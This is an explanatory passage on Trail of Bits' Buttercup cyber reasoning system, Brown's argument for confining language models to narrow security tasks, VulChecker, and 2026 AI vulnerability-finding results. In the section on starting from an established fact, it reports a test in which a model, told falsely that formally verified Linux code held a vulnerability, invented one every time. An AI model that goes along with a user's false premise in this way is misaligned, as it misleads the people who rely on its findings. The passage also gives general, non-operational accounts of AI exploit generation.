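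There is better evidence for the choices to use language models in finding vulnerabilities and to check patches repeatedly. Apart from its use of language models, Buttercup's fuzzing was close to standard, yet it found several vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing missed in the laboratory. Experts who read the Claude Code patches that passed all the automatic tests found 38% of them wrong, compared with 21% of the patches that Buttercup submitted. The two figures cover different sets of vulnerabilities, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tended to test patches against several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review its own work, and Buttercup did the first and last.

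Nobody has measured how much each part of Buttercup contributed. That would require removing the parts one at a time and rerunning the system under the same conditions, which Zhang and colleagues judged too expensive for their study. The final also cannot show how well the design works on private code. Brown told OpenSSF that patching was probably easier in AIxCC because the models had been trained on the open-source projects.

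### Open-source release and later use

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems. Trail of Bits released the semifinal and final versions of Buttercup in August 2025, but it does not maintain them, and they depend on competition infrastructure that no longer exists.

The team also spent the month after its final submission making a separate version that runs on a laptop. It needs at least 8 processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, 100 gigabytes of disk space and a paid account with a language model provider. Users can set a spending limit. In a demonstration, this version finds and patches a planted vulnerability in less than ten minutes.

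According to the project's instructions, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)*, the laptop version works only on C and Java projects that already have fuzzing harnesses and are compatible with OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. A developer who has never fuzzed a program would have to write harnesses first.

Brown said shortly after the release that Trail of Bits would set aside a significant part of the prize for maintenance, and that the original developers were among those doing the work. The company had already made several updates and accepted a few small contributions from outsiders. DARPA and ARPA-H offered each finalist another $200,000 to integrate its system into important software.

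Public sources show little of what followed. A March 2026 copy of the repository's front page shows 841 recorded changes but not the date of the latest one. In June 2026 the project page still described Buttercup as open for the security community to use and extend, but listed no vulnerabilities found outside the competition. By then, Brown had left for RunSybil. In August 2026 the newest post in the Trail of Bits blog series on AIxCC was still the one about winning second place.

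The other finalists' systems have had similar difficulties. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven systems and called them largely unusable outside their original teams. That is somewhat harsh on Buttercup, which their own comparison lists as one of three systems with standalone versions. Their other main criticism, that parts of different systems are hard to combine, does apply to Buttercup. For example, a researcher cannot easily use its patcher with the fuzzing from Atlantis.

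Chin and colleagues, most of them from Georgia Tech, built a common platform to solve this problem and moved Atlantis onto it first. Atlantis then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, including three high-severity bugs.

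## Which security tasks he would give to a language model

Brown argues for breaking a security problem into parts rather than handing the whole problem to a language model. He would use ordinary code, including conventional software analysis, wherever a programmer can specify the steps. He would use a language model only for small tasks where it has plenty of context and starts from an established fact. Buttercup followed this plan.

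He made the argument most fully to Unsupervised Learning in August 2025 and repeated much of it to OpenSSF around September 2025. He had given an earlier version in an interview at DEF CON in August 2024.

### Fixed steps and learned patterns

In the 2024 interview, which Trail of Bits summarized briefly in *Inside DEF CON*, Brown distinguished prescriptive methods from descriptive ones. With a prescriptive method, a programmer writes an algorithm and the computer follows it. With a descriptive method, the programmer supplies many examples of right and wrong answers, and the system learns to tell them apart. Brown was fairly optimistic about AI then. He thought that conventional ways of finding and fixing bugs were yielding diminishing returns, and that AI could take on "fuzzy" problems for which there were too few specialists.

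A year later he illustrated the difference with two standard problems. Finding the shortest route through many cities is very hard, but simple rules usually give a good route, so a programmer can prescribe the steps. Nobody can write rules that recognise a cat in every pose, or when its face is half hidden. But there are millions of pictures of cats, and a model that learns from them will do much better than the rules, even if it makes mistakes.

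Brown put finding a crashing input in the first group, because a fuzzer can keep trying inputs. He thought language models were bad at it because they read source code much as they read English, while a crash depends on what the compiled program does on real hardware. He told OpenSSF that the models were also bad at producing an input that reaches a chosen point in a program.

He put patch writing in the second group. Conventional tools could add an obvious missing length check, but he knew of none that could repair more unusual bugs. Language models had learned from many small bug fixes in open-source projects. The task is also narrow, since the model receives the faulty code and information about the flaw and has to change only a few lines. Brown compared the model to a junior developer, who would probably make a mess of a whole application but could often fix one bug.

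### Starting from an established fact

The fuzzer has already proved that the vulnerability exists, so a patching model can take it as given. Brown considered this essential, because he thought models were good at building on a fact but bad at deciding whether something was true.

His main evidence was an unpublished test by a colleague at Trail of Bits, who used parts of Linux that, according to Brown, had a formal proof of correctness (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification). The colleague told a language model several hundred times that a piece of this code contained a vulnerability and asked where it was. The model reported one every time.

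This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the question contained a false statement and so the test mostly measured whether the model would contradict the user. When the researchers asked whether there was a vulnerability at all, the model made fewer mistakes, though Brown said it still made quite a lot. He gave no error rate for this fairer question and did not name the model. A formal proof also covers only the properties in the specification, so it does not rule out every vulnerability.

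### His tests for a suitable task

Brown told Unsupervised Learning that before using AI, he checks whether it suits the task. He considers, among other things, whether the model has enough examples to draw on. It does for patching common open-source software, but not for reverse engineering the built-in software of an obscure chip, because the internet has hardly any examples of that.

The other test is whether the examples have a pattern that a model can learn. House prices do, because every house has a floor area, a number of rooms and a location, and its price tends to vary with them. Vulnerabilities are much less alike. A flaw that lets one website send requests in a visitor's name has almost nothing in common with a memory error in a router, and the two may not even be visible in the same form of the code.

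Brown used the term loosely when he called security problems "non-differentiable". The usual way of training a neural network requires its error to change smoothly as the network's internal numbers change, which can happen whatever the subject. He made a more useful point that a model trained on one kind of vulnerability may learn little about another.

He also warned against giving a model too much text. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers had been making these windows much larger, but Brown said that this was "not always your friend". He would use a million tokens for a task that needed them, but if 1,000 or 10,000 were enough, he expected better results from the shorter text, because irrelevant text dilutes the model's attention to the important parts. Mistakes also stay in the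 window, so a model that does the third step before the second still has the misplaced work in its context when it tries to recover. Brown gave no measurements for these claims.

### VulChecker

Brown had dealt with a shortage of examples before, when he worked on single-purpose models. He was one of the eight authors, most of them at Georgia Tech, of *VulChecker* (Mirsky, Macon and colleagues, 2023), which trained neural networks to find five kinds of vulnerability in C and C++ code. VulChecker identified the line and the kind of flaw, whereas earlier neural networks typically flagged a whole function or region of code and left a developer to search hundreds of lines.

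VulChecker first translates the source code into a simpler form, partway to a binary, in which each instruction does only one thing. It then represents the program as a graph in which each point is an instruction. One kind of link connects an instruction to those that can run next, and a second kind connects an instruction that produces a value to those that use it.

These links help with flaws whose cause and effect are far apart. In a "double free", for example, a program releases the same block of memory twice, and the two releases may be hundreds of lines apart. But both use the same memory address, so they can be close together in the graph. VulChecker finds every instruction that releases memory and cuts out the part of the graph that leads to it, going back up to 50 links. A neural network passes information along the links for 50 rounds and then estimates whether the release is a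 vulnerability. Each of the five kinds of flaw has its own model, which fits Brown's later point that different vulnerabilities have little in common.

Training needed thousands of examples with the exact faulty line marked, and no large collection of this kind existed for real software. A public collection of short artificial programs had marked flaws, but real programs are much longer and messier. Mirsky and colleagues therefore cut the graph of an artificial flaw in half and inserted the halves at different points along a path through a real program's graph, so the model had to connect the flaw's cause to its effect across irrelevant real code. Using 20 real projects, they produced about 6,000 to 24,000 examples for each kind of flaw.

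The model trained on the combined graphs scored 0.97 at finding integer overflows (calculations whose result is too large to store) in real projects, compared with 0.54 for a model trained only on artificial programs. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The main test used 19 open-source projects with about 35 known vulnerabilities. Mirsky and colleagues adjusted VulChecker to give roughly as many false alarms as Helix QAC, a commercial static analysis tool. VulChecker found 24 of the vulnerabilities and Helix QAC found 4. VulChecker wrongly flagged 458 lines, against 478 for Helix QAC, so the abstract's description of "nearly zero false positives" is misleading. At a stricter setting, VulChecker found 17 vulnerabilities with 100 false alarms. Mirsky and colleagues also appear to have tuned the model on the same vulnerabilities, which would inflate its results.

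In a second test, on projects without marked vulnerabilities, an analyst checked the 100 strongest warnings for each of five kinds of flaw. The analyst judged 260 of the 500 to be at least plausible. Some of these matched 17 known vulnerabilities, and one pointed to a new, exploitable flaw in code that reads PDF files.

General-purpose language models that can run tools have since largely replaced specialised detectors like VulChecker. These models don't need a separate training set for each kind of flaw, and the same model can investigate a suspected vulnerability and write the patch. Brown's team considered training a general-purpose model further on open-source software for Buttercup, but the AIxCC rules did not allow it.

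### Compounding errors

Brown's main argument for limiting the use of language models is that small errors add up. He asked Unsupervised Learning's listeners to imagine a model that has to solve 15 problems in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and every answer has to be right, the whole sequence succeeds 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). If ordinary code can do 12 of the steps without error, the model has only three left, and the success rate rises to 97%.

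Brown's spoken figures were less accurate, though the errors don't change his general point. He said that the 15-step sequence might be wrong almost 80% of the time, which is about right if each step is 90% reliable, but not if each is 99% reliable. He also said that a fleet of ten helicopters, with five flights a day in total, would be gone within two months if 1% of flights ended in a loss. On average it would take about 200 days.

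A more important omission from the calculation is the effect of checking each answer. Suppose a checker catches every error and the model then gets one more try, again with a 99% chance of success. A step now fails only if both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. Fifteen such steps all succeed about 99.85% of the time. The table also shows a checker that catches only half of the errors:

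| Steps done by the model | No checker | Half of errors caught | Every error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86.0% | 92.7% | 99.85% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.97% |

Fifteen steps with a perfect checker are therefore more reliable than three with no checker. On these assumptions, a good checker can matter more than reducing the number of steps the model performs.

Real checkers are less reliable than this. Running a program is a very good way to confirm that an input crashes it, but tests can miss a bad patch, as happened with some of Buttercup's wrong submissions. A second try may also fail for the same reason as the first if the model has misunderstood the code.

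Brown wanted fewer steps and good checks. He told OpenSSF that his team gave the models tools to make sure their outputs were valid before the next stage. He preferred ordinary code for the final check because he thought a model would tend either to approve the work or, if the question suggested a fault, to report one that didn't exist.

He also used ordinary code to set the order of the steps, and saw little to gain from letting a reasoning model plan them. He said the model would at best work out the sequence his team had already written, and would cost more.

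### Where he changed his mind

Brown had expected language models to do worse than they did at their two main tasks in Buttercup, writing patches and generating seeds. He told OpenSSF that at one point he thought the competition would rely too much on AI and fail, and that he would then be able to say he had warned everyone. But in both the semifinal and the final, Buttercup patched a much larger share of vulnerabilities than he had expected.

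He told Unsupervised Learning that he came away with a "healthier respect" for the models. He kept his general argument, since both jobs were narrow and gave the model plenty of context. But he had underestimated the models even on tasks he thought suited them, which is a reason for caution about his view of the tasks he considered unsuitable.

### Finding vulnerabilities in 2026

Brown's 2025 view that language models are bad at finding vulnerabilities is now out of date. In January 2026 an AI system found all 12 newly announced vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a post by the AI system's makers. People chose the targets and supervised the system, but did not look for the vulnerabilities themselves.

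In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. It found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were already very good too. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But companies were also spending much more on the search, so the increase does not show how much better the new model was. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four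 false alarms.

If earlier models were already so capable, Brown's claim may have been going out of date when he made it. But he was mostly describing a model that reads code and answers a question, while newer systems can run the program, see what happens and try again.

The change is clearest in finding inputs that crash a program, a task that Brown gave to fuzzers. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model receives a description of a past vulnerability and must make the program crash. An updated version of OpenAI's security model GPT-5.5-Cyber had succeeded on 85.6% of the tasks by June 2026. However, the description gives the model the kind of starting fact that Brown recommended, so CyberGym tests only part of the job.

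In November, OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had helped find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun distributing fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

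In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, one automated run confirmed and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities that could give a user extra privileges. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. About a third of the vulnerabilities were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

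These results also bear on whether the model or the system around it matters more. With the same research setup, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 working exploits in Linux, while GPT-6 Cyber produced 948, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). A better model alone increased the number of exploits almost sixfold, although Brown had put more weight on the design of the system.

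His advice to divide the work has held up better. OpenAI's system has separate stages for finding a vulnerability, confirming it, judging whether an attacker could use it, and writing a patch. These stages resemble Buttercup's, although language models now do much more of the work.

Of Brown's views, his insistence on proof has held up best. OpenAI gave Mozilla reproducible tests along with its findings. Epoch AI attributes the low number of false alarms from Mythos Preview partly to its ability to build working exploits, which confirm that a vulnerability is real. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare recommends using one model to find vulnerabilities and a different one to check them, and expects to reduce thousands of possible findings to a short list. Brown would probably have preferred to check them with ordinary code, but the reason for checking is the same.

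Early users of Mythos Preview and similar models still had to direct them and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

The 2026 results provide less evidence about Brown's test of whether a model has enough examples. Linux, Firefox, OpenSSL and curl are famous open-source projects, so models have probably seen their code in training. Success on them does not show that a model would do as well on the obscure chip in his example. Models may also be limited against well-defended systems. The security testing company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

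Brown does not appear to have commented publicly on these results or updated his argument since joining RunSybil.

### Securing AI systems

In the 2024 DEF CON interview, Brown also warned that a security team's usual methods would not be enough to secure AI systems themselves. He had given the same warning two months earlier, when he announced his training course.

He wanted developers to harden AI systems early, before flaws became expensive to remove, and not to repeat the avoidable security mistakes that early makers of interactive websites, mobile apps and blockchain software had made. The published summary contains no specific measures, so this advice is general and much less developed than his argument about where to use language models. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment or the wider risks of AI.
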